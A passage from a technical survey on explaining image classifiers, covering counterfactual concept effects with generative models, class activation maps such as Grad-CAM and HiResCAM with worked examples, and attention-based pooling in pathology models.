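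The drawback is that the curve describes the part of the model that doesn't use the picture. If the photo carries some of the same information as a column, the data may not determine how to divide the effect between them. Reuter and colleagues randomly dropped whole terms during training to reduce this problem, and suggest that newer methods might do better. Unrealistic combinations of inputs also come back in a network that doesn't keep the terms separate. For example, if the photo showed the flat itself, the procedure would pair eight bedrooms with a picture of a studio.

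### Properties that can be set exactly

A researcher can easily change the brightness of a photograph by multiplying its pixel values by a constant. Position, size and rotation are just as easy to control if the researcher pasted the object into the scene or rendered it from a 3D model. To compute partial dependence, the researcher redraws each picture at every grid value, keeping everything else fixed, and averages the class scores at each value. The plot's horizontal axis then has a real unit, such as degrees or pixels. For images, this is the closest equivalent to overwriting one column of a data table with a fixed value.

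But few properties allow it. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench* that rendering requires a 3D model for every class, and that weather such as snow is very hard to render. A curve measured on rendered objects may also not hold for photographs. Simple digital corruptions are easy to apply to any photograph, but they don't look much like real changes.

Sorting existing photographs into groups by the measured property and averaging the scores in each group produces a marginal plot. As with tables, this plot mixes the effect of the property with the effects of anything correlated with it. For example, many dark photographs show night scenes, so they differ from bright ones in more than brightness.

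Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, found this problem in a well-known test set of portraits of members of parliament. Very few of the men have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair, so comparing error rates by skin colour partly means comparing hair lengths. On such portraits, gender classifiers seemed to have biases related to gender and skin colour. On synthetic faces matched for other attributes, Balakrishnan and colleagues found biases related to gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

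### The causal concept effect

No formula lengthens the hair in a photograph. A *generative model*, a network that produces new images, can often do it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used such models to measure how much a concept $C$, such as eyeglasses, changes a classifier's output:

$$CaCE(C, f) = E\big[f(I)\,|\,do(C=1)\big] - E\big[f(I)\,|\,do(C=0)\big]$$

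Here $I$ is the image, and $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to the image rather than selecting images that already have it.

This is partial dependence at two points. Write the image as $I = g(C, U)$, where $g$ is the process that produces it and $U$ stands for everything else that goes into it. The classifier and the process together form one function, $h(C, U) = f(g(C, U))$. Setting $C$ by hand leaves the distribution of $U$ as it was, so

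$$E\big[f(I)\,|\,do(C=c)\big] = E_U\big[h(c, U)\big] = PD_h(c)$$

which is Friedman's definition with $C$ as the feature. The causal concept effect is $PD_h(1) - PD_h(0)$, and a concept with more than two levels would give a longer curve. Leaving out the *do* gives $E[f(I)|C=1] - E[f(I)|C=0]$, the difference between two points on a marginal plot. Goyal and colleagues used this observed difference as a baseline.

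As with any partial dependence curve, opposite effects on different faces can cancel out in the average. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is false for concepts that exclude each other.

To test their estimates, Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could make the change themselves and compute the exact effect. One had pictures of a single bar, which a small non-convolutional network classified as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour. Another had photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with a pasted object, which a convolutional network classified. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When classes were easy to tell apart, the classifiers tended not to use the object, and the exact effect was zero.

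The estimates used a generator that was trained on the same kind of data as the classifier and took the concept as one of its inputs. The generator produced either both pictures of a pair, identical except for the concept, or only the counterpart to a real picture.

| Data, and share of each class that is red or has the object | Exact effect | Both pictures generated | One real, one generated | Observed difference |
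|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Generating both pictures gave an estimate close to the exact effect every time, and the observed difference was always too large. The other estimate is more worrying because it can be far too small. For the bars in the third row, it was 0.04 when the exact effect was 0.39, so an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the network hardly used colour.

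In another bar dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The classifier still learned not to use colour, and the exact effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an older method that scores concepts from a network's internal features, gave colour the maximum score of 1. So a correlation in the training data doesn't always lead a classifier to learn a shortcut, and a method that mostly detects the correlation will produce false positives.

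Results on coloured handwritten digits were similar. The exact effects ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, and the estimates from fully generated pairs stayed within 0.003 of them, while the observed difference was 1.6 to 2.1 times too large.

There was no exact answer for photographs of celebrities, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, a different generator. They trained networks to separate women from men on data in which blond hair, the concept being tested, was more common in women. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blond hair, StarGAN gave 0.52 and their two methods gave 0.59 and 0.51. This agreement is weaker evidence than the earlier tests, because two generators can have the same error.

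### From two points to a curve

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, drew whole curves for a convolutional network that detects smiles and is right about 89% of the time. Their generator $G$ turns a code $z$ of 128 numbers into a face. For each attribute, such as youth or heavy makeup, they estimated the codes of 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, $d_a$, served as the attribute's axis. They then plotted

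$$S(\lambda) = E_z\big[f(G(z + \lambda d_a)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

for $\lambda$ from −1 to 1. This differs a little from partial dependence, which sets a feature to the same value in every case. Here every face moves by the same amount from wherever it started, so a face that already has heavy makeup gets more. The curve is an average of ICE curves, each measured from its own starting point.

The curves for five attributes were roughly straight and were steeper among faces whose smile score was already near the threshold. For some faces, the prediction flipped even though the researchers saw no change in the mouth.

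### When the generator changes too much

Moving along the makeup direction also changed the hair in some faces, or added or removed beards. Makeup, hair length and beards are correlated in the photographs that Denton and colleagues used for training, and their generator had not fully separated them. The researchers therefore say that a steep curve could mean the classifier responds to the attribute on the axis or to something else that changed with it.

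A small calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose the score is $f = w_a a + w_b b$, where $a$ is the amount of makeup and $b$ is hair length, and suppose that each step along the makeup direction adds 1 to $a$ and $\delta$ to $b$. The slope of the curve is then

$$w_a + \delta\, w_b$$

If $\delta = 0.4$, a classifier that ignores makeup, with $w_a = 0$ and $w_b = 0.5$, has a slope of 0.2. With $w_a = 0.2$ and $w_b = -0.5$, the slope is zero, although the classifier uses both attributes. Averaging over more faces makes the estimate of the slope more precise but does not correct this error.

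In a table, the other features stay fixed but the rows can become unrealistic. Images have nearly the opposite problem, because a generator trained to make realistic pictures may avoid unrealistic combinations by changing other features too. In the extreme case, a generator that always drew the kind of face that normally has heavy makeup would reproduce the marginal plot exactly.

Denton and colleagues made sure that smiling faces were equally common on both sides of each boundary, so that moving along the direction would not also change the smile, and then inspected the generated faces. This deals with the most damaging confound, but hair and beards may still change along with makeup. Their makeup curve therefore can't establish that the network responds to makeup, but it is fairly good evidence that the smile detector responds to something other than the smile, which may be all an auditor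 needs.

Goyal and colleagues ran two diagnostic tests on the coloured digits. The first used the digit itself as the concept, which should have a large effect, and its effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second used a random label, and its effect was 0.003. They warn that passing these tests does not prove an estimate correct. The second test seems especially weak here, because the generator confound arises from correlated concepts and a random label is correlated with nothing.

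The most thorough check is to ask people what changed. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that earlier studies assumed a generator could alter one attribute at a time, which would require training data without correlations. They generated grids of faces in which, for example, hair length varies along one axis and skin tone along the other, and had annotators rate the attributes of every face. Their analysis uses these perceived attributes instead of the intended ones, and adjusts for other attributes that changed. An attribute that nobody rated can still bias the results.

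Human ratings are also expensive at scale. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 555,000 of them to check 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces. A classifier could rate images more cheaply. *Causality–Δ* makes small random changes to a generator's input and records which of a classifier's attribute scores change together. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided labels from classifiers, because a classifier trained on data with the same correlations would reintroduce those correlations.

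In the Airbnb model, the confound is instead in how the shift is labelled. Reuter and colleagues shift the code $z$, which is the input to the price term $f_{\text{img}}$, so their curves describe the model's response to the shift exactly. When they moved every Cape Town host's photo in the direction labelled "attractive", the predicted prices rose. But that direction came from labels on celebrity photographs and may include age or makeup, so the rise may not be due to attractiveness alone.

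They also tested the method on artificial pictures of a white square on a grey background, where the outcome depended on the square's horizontal position. The recovered effects matched the true ones well, with an $R^2$ (1 is a perfect match) of 0.996 for a straight line, 0.952 for a wave and 0.882 for a steep power curve. But the squares were placed at random, so there were no correlated attributes for the method to confuse.

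### Edits made by diffusion models

Most of the face studies used generators that cover a single kind of image. *Diffusion models*, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, can edit many kinds of scene from a written description. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses a vision-language model to list attributes that might matter, arranged from broad to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". A diffusion model then adds each attribute to a set of sample pictures, and the attribute's score is the average classifier score over the edited pictures.

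That average is $\widehat{PD}(v)$ at a single value, "present". The search keeps the attributes with the highest scores and tries their subtypes, retaining a subtype only if it scores higher than its parent. Kazimi and colleagues applied this search to convolutional networks that classify birds, pets, food, clothing and places, among others. It produces a ranking of attributes with example pictures, not a curve. Because the search follows rising scores, it can miss an attribute that lowers them.

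Dünkel and colleagues plotted curves of accuracy rather than partial dependence. They trained small add-ons to a diffusion model, each of which adds an adjustable amount of one change, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, to pictures of one class. They tested more than 40 classifiers, several of them convolutional, with 14 such changes at five strengths. They also recorded each picture's *failure point*, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. The spread of these points preserves some of what an average hides, much as ICE curves do. Snow caused failures gradually, while the cartoon style caused many at about the same strength, perhaps because the classifiers began to label the pictures "comic book", which is hardly a mistake.

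At high strengths the object may disappear from the picture, and then we can learn nothing about the classifier from a wrong answer. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that caught 88% of such pictures and discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter, which compares each picture with a text description, caught 90% but discarded 36%. Many of the good pictures it discarded were hard to classify, so the classifier's accuracy seemed to fall less than it did. The steepness of the curve therefore depends partly on the filter. Dünkel and colleagues also acknowledge that not every failure is due to the intended change, because the diffusion model introduces correlations from its own training data.

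Few studies have applied partial dependence directly to images. Researchers who compute something close to it tend to call it a concept effect or a sensitivity analysis. The recent work with diffusion models reports single points or accuracies rather than the class scores that a partial dependence plot would show.

### Rules about parts

A global explanation of an image classifier can be a list of rules instead of a curve. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) produce rules such as "head, wing and beak are enough for this bird". For the bird and car datasets, they label the parts in about 15% of the pictures by hand. A program then copies the labels to other pictures by matching a convolutional network's features. In a test on 158 categories, it labelled 84% of segments correctly on average. For each picture, they search for the smallest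 sets of segments that keep the class score at 90% or more of its original value when everything else is blurred. They turn these sets into rules by replacing the segments with part names, then repeatedly pick the rule that covers the most pictures not yet covered, until the list covers them all.

The list also gives the number of pictures each rule covers. The method uses no generator, so nothing else can change along with the concept, the way hair changed with makeup. But heavily blurred pictures are unlike the training data, and about one label in six is wrong. The rules also show only which parts are sufficient for a high score, not how the score would change with a longer beak. Rathore and Tadepalli add that the same rule might hold for several classes.

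They also tried rules about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body", and removed those that mention the background because they did not consider them meaningful. Removing these rules reduced the number of pictures covered. The deleted rules may have been the most useful ones for someone checking for shortcuts, since such a check is meant to find a network that recognises a bird by its background.

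## How attention maps are computed from a trained network

Computing an attention map requires access to the network's feature maps, but no edited pictures or generator. The simplest method, Zhou and colleagues' *class activation mapping* (CAM), adds up weighted feature maps. Most later methods do the same and differ mainly in where the weights come from.

### Splitting the class score by location

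CAM works on networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, where the class score $S_c$ is the sum of the pooled values $F_k$ times the weights $w_k^c$. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in the map. Writing out the average and changing the order of the sums gives

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\,\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

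The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Suppose one cell has the value 3 in a feature map that responds to ears and 1 in a feature map that responds to whiskers, and the weights for "dog" are 2 and −1. That cell of the dog map is then $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. Averaging all the cells of the map gives the class score, so each location's share is exact. (A linear layer usually adds a constant as well, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero.)

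The map shows each patch's share of the class score, not of the probability. If a patch of fur adds 2 to both the dog score and the cat score, it is bright on both maps but doesn't help distinguish dog from cat.

This simple sum works only if the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the later layers of several well-known networks, add a new convolutional layer and the pooling, and retrain them on 1.3 million pictures. The share of pictures for which the top answer was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for the older AlexNet. A map made this way explains the altered network, which may not use the same parts of a picture as the original. Some later designs, such as ResNet and DenseNet, already have the required ending and don't need to be altered.

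The type of pooling also affects what the network learns to use. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling encourages a network to find every part of an object that helps identify it, whereas max pooling, which keeps only the largest value, encourages it to find just one. In their tests, networks trained with each method classified about equally well, but those with average pooling located objects slightly better.

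According to the abstract of the published version, the method "exposes the implicit attention" of convolutional networks, and this phrase may be one source of the name "attention map". The weighted sum is the only part of the calculation that corresponds to attention.

### Grad-CAM in steps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction on the network's design. Their method works on a trained network as it stands, whatever layers come after the feature maps, and takes these steps:

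1. Run the picture through the network and choose a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every feature map in that layer. This is the rate at which the class score would change if that cell's value changed slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

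4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative values to zero. The function that does this is called ReLU:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and lay them over the picture as colours.

Computing the gradients takes one partial backward pass through the network, so a map takes little more computation than a prediction. In a network of the kind CAM requires, the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell of feature map $k$, so the average gradient is also $w_k^c/Z$. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM map with its negative values set to zero, since the rescaling cancels the factor $1/Z$.

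The score can be for a class or any other output that has a gradient, such as the probability of a word in a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network for the colour of a fire hydrant that was red with a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covered the lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered the cap. This is a single picture that they selected, but it illustrates why the method became popular, since a map that looked the same for every answer would not explain any of them.

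### What the steps discard

The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a score rises with a cell's value $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays level, so that $S = \min(a, 1)$. At $a = 4$ the gradient is zero and Grad-CAM assigns the cell no importance, although setting $a$ to zero would reduce the score to zero. Researchers call this *saturation*.

Averaging the gradients discards where the score responds to each channel. Summing the channels then discards which channels made a location bright, and positive and negative contributions at the same location can cancel.

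Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by how well the maps locate objects. They drew a box around the brightest area and counted a picture as wrong if either the box or the predicted class was wrong. The error was 59.65% with the step and 74.98% without it. Replacing each gradient by its absolute value lowered the error to 58.19%, but they kept the ordinary gradients because the alternative maps looked a bit worse. Both criteria measure whether a map looks right to a person, not whether it shows what the network uses. A network that scores "dog" lower because of whiskers is using the whiskers, even though this step removes them from the map. To show such evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients, which produces a map of the regions that count against the class.

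Rescaling discards the size of the values, so the brightest place on every map has the value 1, however little it contributed. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat so that VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the breed of the dog, about $10^{-20}$. The map for "boxer" still fell on the dog. They present this as robustness to misleading noise, and it may be useful for locating the dog. But a clear bright patch for a class does not show that the network gave that class a high probability, and the map for "boxer" does not explain why the network classified the picture as "airliner".

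### An example with four cells

The effect of averaging is easiest to see in a network with a single feature map of two rows and two columns:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the class score is the value of the top-left cell. The gradient is 1 at that cell and 0 at the other three, so the channel's weight is $1/4 = 0.25$. Multiplying the feature map by 0.25 gives 1 at both the top left and the bottom right. The Grad-CAM map therefore marks both corners equally, although the score depends only on the top-left one.

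Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the fault to the averaging step and leave it out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example this gives 4 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right, which is correct.

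A second network, whose score is the average of all four cells, shows what Grad-CAM cannot distinguish:

| | Score uses the top-left cell only | Score averages all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient at top left, bottom right | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM at top left, bottom right | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| HiResCAM at top left, bottom right | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Grad-CAM produces identical maps for the two networks, so a user who sees only the map can't tell which network produced it. The map highlights both corners, which is right for the network that averages but wrong for the network that uses only one corner.

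Averaging the gradient can also brighten a place that lowers the score. If the feature map is 4 at both the top left and bottom right, and the gradient is 3 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, the class score is $12 - 4 = 8$ and the channel's weight is $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. Grad-CAM gives both corners 2, while HiResCAM gives them 12 and −4. A single weight can only scale a feature map or reverse its sign, so the places where the map is strongest stay the strongest whether or not the later layers use them.

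The effect of averaging the gradients depends on the network's last layers. With average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same everywhere in a feature map, so averaging doesn't change it, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree at the last convolutional layer. If one linear layer takes the feature maps without pooling, each cell has its own weight. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM then matches how the score is calculated, while Grad-CAM may not. With several dense layers, as in the original VGG, neither method is guaranteed to do so.

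To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the average pooling. They showed people 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet version. For dogs, raters judged the Grad-CAM highlight larger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM highlight larger 14% of the time. Most other kinds of object showed the same pattern, but potted plants strongly reversed it. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects. Grad-CAM may therefore be preferable for outlining an object, but its larger highlights are a problem when checking for a shortcut, because a map that spreads over the dog can hide the fact that the network used only its collar.

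### Other sources for the weights

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) keeps one weight per channel but computes it from a weighted combination of the positive gradients instead of the plain average. This change is meant to improve maps for pictures that contain several objects of the same class. The weights in the combination come from higher-order derivatives, which may be unstable to compute, according to *FD-CAM* (2022). The method would still fail on the four-cell example, because there is only one feature map and any single positive weight makes both corners equally bright.

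Other methods avoid gradients by running the network again. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) enlarges each feature map to the size of the picture and uses it as a mask, leaving visible only the areas where the map is strong. The network's score for the masked picture becomes that map's weight. This avoids the problem of saturation, because the weight doesn't depend on how the score responds to a tiny change. But the masked pictures have large dark areas and are unlike the network's training data, so the method is open to the same objection as partial dependence with correlated features.

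*Ablation-CAM* leaves the picture alone and removes a feature map. As *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the formula, the weight is the relative drop in the class score:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_{c,k}}{S_c}$$

Here $S_{c,k}$ is the score after removing feature map $k$. Removing it means setting its values to zero or, as *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes it, to their average. In the saturated example, $S = \min(a,1)$, setting $a$ to zero takes the score from 1 to 0, so the weight is 1 and the cell appears in the map. In the four-cell example, the score drops from 4 to 0, the weight is again 1, and the map is 4 at both corners. Ablation-CAM correctly shows that the channel matters, but not where in the channel the score comes from.

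Running the network once per channel is slow, because a layer may have hundreds or thousands of channels. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM took 0.023 seconds per picture on average and Score-CAM took 3.378 seconds, almost 150 times as long. Group-CAM, which masks the picture with groups of similar feature maps, took 0.479 seconds. Other methods don't use feature maps and instead search directly for the regions of the picture that most affect the score. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such searches now perform best on tests that delete or insert parts of the picture.

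*LayerCAM* gives each location its own weight. In the form Xu and colleagues use, it multiplies every cell by its gradient, adds up the channels and sets negative values to zero. This is HiResCAM followed by ReLU, so it gets the four-cell example right.

*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) computes the principal components of the feature maps and draws the first, which is the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. It uses neither gradients nor the class score, so the map is the same for "cat" as for "dog". Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count it as an advantage that the map is robust to classification errors made in the network's final dense layers. This robustness is useful for finding objects, but it is a serious drawback for explaining a prediction, because a map that does not change when those layers make a mistake cannot help anyone find the mistake. Eigen-CAM shows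 the dominant pattern in the feature maps, which the rest of the network may or may not use.

### Combining two maps

Since the methods produce different maps for the same prediction, some researchers combine them. Dekdegue and colleagues regard gradient-based maps as precise but noisy and incomplete, and maps from masked pictures as more complete but too smooth. Their method, Fusion-CAM, starts with a Grad-CAM map and a Score-CAM map, and sets the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM values to zero to remove noise. It then masks the picture with each map separately, and weights the map by how much the masked picture's score exceeds that of a black picture. Finally, it adds the two weighted maps to produce an intermediate map.

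The last step compares this intermediate map with the Score-CAM map, after weighting both again in the same way. At each pixel $p$, with values $L_1(p)$ and $L_2(p)$, the agreement is $s = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$ and the final value is

$$s \cdot \max(L_1, L_2) + (1-s)\cdot\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}$$

If the two maps have values of 0.9 and 0.8 at a location, their agreement is 0.9 and the result is 0.895, close to the larger value. If the values are 0.9 and 0.1, the agreement is only 0.2 and the result is 0.58. The result is never below the average of the two values, so a location with a high value in only one map still appears fairly bright.

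Dekdegue and colleagues take agreement between the Score-CAM map and the intermediate map as a sign of reliable evidence. But the intermediate map contains the Score-CAM map, so the two will agree to some extent regardless. Two maps from the same network could also agree because they share a fault, such as giving each channel a single weight.

The Fusion-CAM paper also presents wider coverage of the object as an advantage. For example, its map covers the whole of a black grouse where other methods mark only the top or bottom. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the network used. The main results are for ResNet50, which ends in average pooling and one linear layer. For such a network, a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer already shows each location's positive contribution to the class score. If it leaves half of the bird dark, the locations there probably added little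 to the score, and filling them in makes the map more plausible but less faithful. Fusion-CAM scores better than other methods on tests that mask the picture according to the map, but these tests probably favour it because its own weights also come from masked pictures.

### A coarse grid over a detailed picture

All the CAM methods produce a grid the size of the layer's feature maps. At the last convolutional layer, this is typically 14 by 14 cells for VGG and 7 by 7 for GoogLeNet. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell then covers 256 pixels for VGG and 1,024 for GoogLeNet.

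Enlarging the map hides how coarse it is. *Bilinear interpolation*, the usual method, gives each pixel a blend of the nearest cells' values, which turns a few squares into a smooth patch with soft edges. The patch's outline comes from this blending. It may appear to follow a dog's head, but the map has no information at that scale. HiResCAM, despite the "high-resolution" in its name, has no more cells than Grad-CAM, though it assigns values to them more accurately.

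A finer grid can help locate objects. Zhou and colleagues cut several layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of a 7 by 7 one. The localisation error fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, even though the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

Enlargement also assumes that a cell's value belongs to the part of the picture beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", though one with some justification, because convolutional layers keep features roughly in place. However, the extra layer that Zhou and colleagues added before the pooling has filters 3 cells wide. With cells 16 pixels apart, it widens the receptive field in VGG from 196 pixels to 228, more than the width of the picture. A cell near the middle can therefore depend on almost the whole picture.

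The patch beneath a cell is usually a fair guess at where its value came from, because the influence is strongest near the centre of the receptive field. However, grass beside a dog may be bright in the map because the cell there responds to the dog, and a bright spot on the dog may come from a watermark next to it. CAM doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it divides the score exactly among the cells of the last layer but not among the pixels.

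Selvaraju and colleagues produce a sharper map, Guided Grad-CAM, by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the pixel-level result of guided backpropagation. In their example, it shows the stripes of a tiger cat. The fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which in Yang and Kim's experiment outlined a dog even for a network that did not need the dog for its task. The stripes may therefore be visible because the network used them, or because they are strong edges inside the area that Grad-CAM marked.

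Another way to get more detail is to take the feature maps from an earlier layer. In the ResNet used in *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022), earlier layers have 28 by 28 and 56 by 56 grids and smaller receptive fields, but the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps from those layers were noisier. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise found that maps from progressively earlier layers located the object less well, which they attribute to the local features those layers detect. For example, an edge filter responds to the dog, the fence and the carpet alike, and the channel's single weight brightens all three in the map.

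Weights for each location should suffer less from this. Xu and colleagues judged maps by masking parts of the input, and found that Grad-CAM gave better maps at the deepest layer of their network while LayerCAM gave better ones at earlier layers. Their network identifies speakers from sound, so the result may not carry over to photographs, but it fits the explanation. Early layers have another disadvantage that no choice of weights removes. More of the network's computation comes after them, and a gradient summarises all of it by its response to tiny changes.

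The coarse grid can also make it hard to tell why a map leaves an object, or part of one, dark. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network to outline objects, the maps missed some bicycles, perhaps because the frames were too thin for a 14 by 14 grid. In another picture, the maps marked two people's faces but not their clothes, perhaps because the network recognised people mainly by their faces. If these explanations are right, the maps were wrong to leave the bicycles dark but correctly showed that the network made little use of the clothes.

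## Attention modules trained as part of the network

Unlike a Grad-CAM map, the weights of an attention module take part in the prediction they are supposed to explain.

### Three ways to weight features

For the module that Jetley and colleagues built, let $\ell_i$ be the list of feature values at location $i$ of a convolutional layer, and let $g$ be a summary of the whole picture from the network's later layers. The module computes a score $c_i$ for how well $\ell_i$ matches $g$. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

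$$a_i = \frac{\exp(c_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j)}, \qquad g_a = \sum_i a_i\,\ell_i$$

The classifier then uses $g_a$ in place of $g$. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, adding such modules at three layers of a VGG network cut the error from 30.6% to 23.0%. Each module has its own map, and the maps may differ. In a picture of a climber, the lowest module's map highlighted mainly the rocky mountain, the middle one the climbing equipment and the highest the central object.

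Jetley and colleagues tried two formulas for the score, $\ell_i \cdot g$ and $u \cdot (\ell_i + g)$, where $u$ is a learned vector. The second gave the best CIFAR-100 result. But its $u \cdot g$ term is the same at every location, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output, so $g$ cancels out and the weights depend only on the local features. Jetley and colleagues suggest that $u$ may learn what objects in general look like. If so, a high weight would mark an object of some kind rather than evidence for the predicted class.

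Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, keep the features as a stack of feature maps $F$ and rescale them twice:

$$F' = M_c(F) \otimes F, \qquad F'' = M_s(F') \otimes F'$$

$M_c$ holds one weight per channel, $M_s$ holds one weight per location, and $\otimes$ multiplies cell by cell. For the channel weights, the module takes the average and the maximum of each feature map, passes both lists through the same small network and adds the results. For the location weights, it takes the average and the maximum across channels at each location and applies a filter 7 cells wide. A sigmoid then maps every weight to a value between 0 and 1. The weights need not add up to one, so all locations can have high weights at once.

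Adding CBAM to ResNet-50 lowered its error on a standard set of photographs from 24.6% to 22.7%. Each of the network's 16 blocks gets its own module, so ResNet-50 produces 16 sets of location weights. Woo and colleagues used Grad-CAM, rather than these weights, to show which regions their networks relied on.

*Attention pooling* comes from Ilse and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, and is now common in pathology. A scanned tissue slide can have billions of pixels, so researchers cut it into patches, from hundreds to tens of thousands of them. They usually have a label only for the whole slide, such as "tumour", and training on groups of items with one label per group is called *multiple instance learning*. A network turns each patch $k$ into a list of features $h_k$, and the module combines the lists:

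$$a_k = \frac{\exp\!\big(w^{T}\tanh(V h_k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(w^{T}\tanh(V h_j)\big)}, \qquad z = \sum_k a_k h_k$$

Here $w$ and $V$ are learned, and a classifier predicts the slide's label from $z$. To draw the heat map, Ilse and colleagues rescale the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then multiply each patch by its rescaled weight.

### Do the weights explain by construction?

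The argument for reading attention weights as an explanation is that the network uses them to compute its output. Reading them doesn't require approximating the network with gradients or feeding it altered images, and if a location's weight were exactly zero, its features would add nothing to the weighted sum. *Predicting Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Response in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Using Pre-Treatment Histopathologic Images* (2025) describes a patch's weight as its contribution to the prediction, and *SCALE* (2026) treats the weights as a measure of each patch's relative contribution. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) calls a ResNet with CBAM an example of "attention-by-design".

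The attention weights affect the prediction, but a large weight does not necessarily mean a large effect. *GCE-MIL* (2026) objects that training optimises the weights only for accurate classification, and that presenting them afterwards as evidence confuses two objectives.

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and many small weights can add up. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches, one with a weight of 0.05 and the rest sharing the other 0.95 equally. After rescaling, the heat map shows a single bright patch on a black slide, although 95% of the weight lies in the black area. A low weight can also apply to a large feature value. In CBAM, a value of 50 with a weight of 0.1 becomes 5, while a value of 2 with a weight of 0.9 becomes only 1.8.

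Later layers then decide what the weighted features count for. If the classifier after the pooling is linear, the class score (leaving out a constant) is

$$S_c = w^c \cdot z = \sum_k a_k\,(w^c \cdot h_k)$$

where $w^c$ holds the classifier's weights for class $c$. The bracket is the score that patch $k$ would get by itself. As *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) points out, a patch's contribution is its attention weight times its own score, and that score can be negative. For three patches, the calculation might look like this:

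| Patch | Attention weight | Own score for "tumour" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

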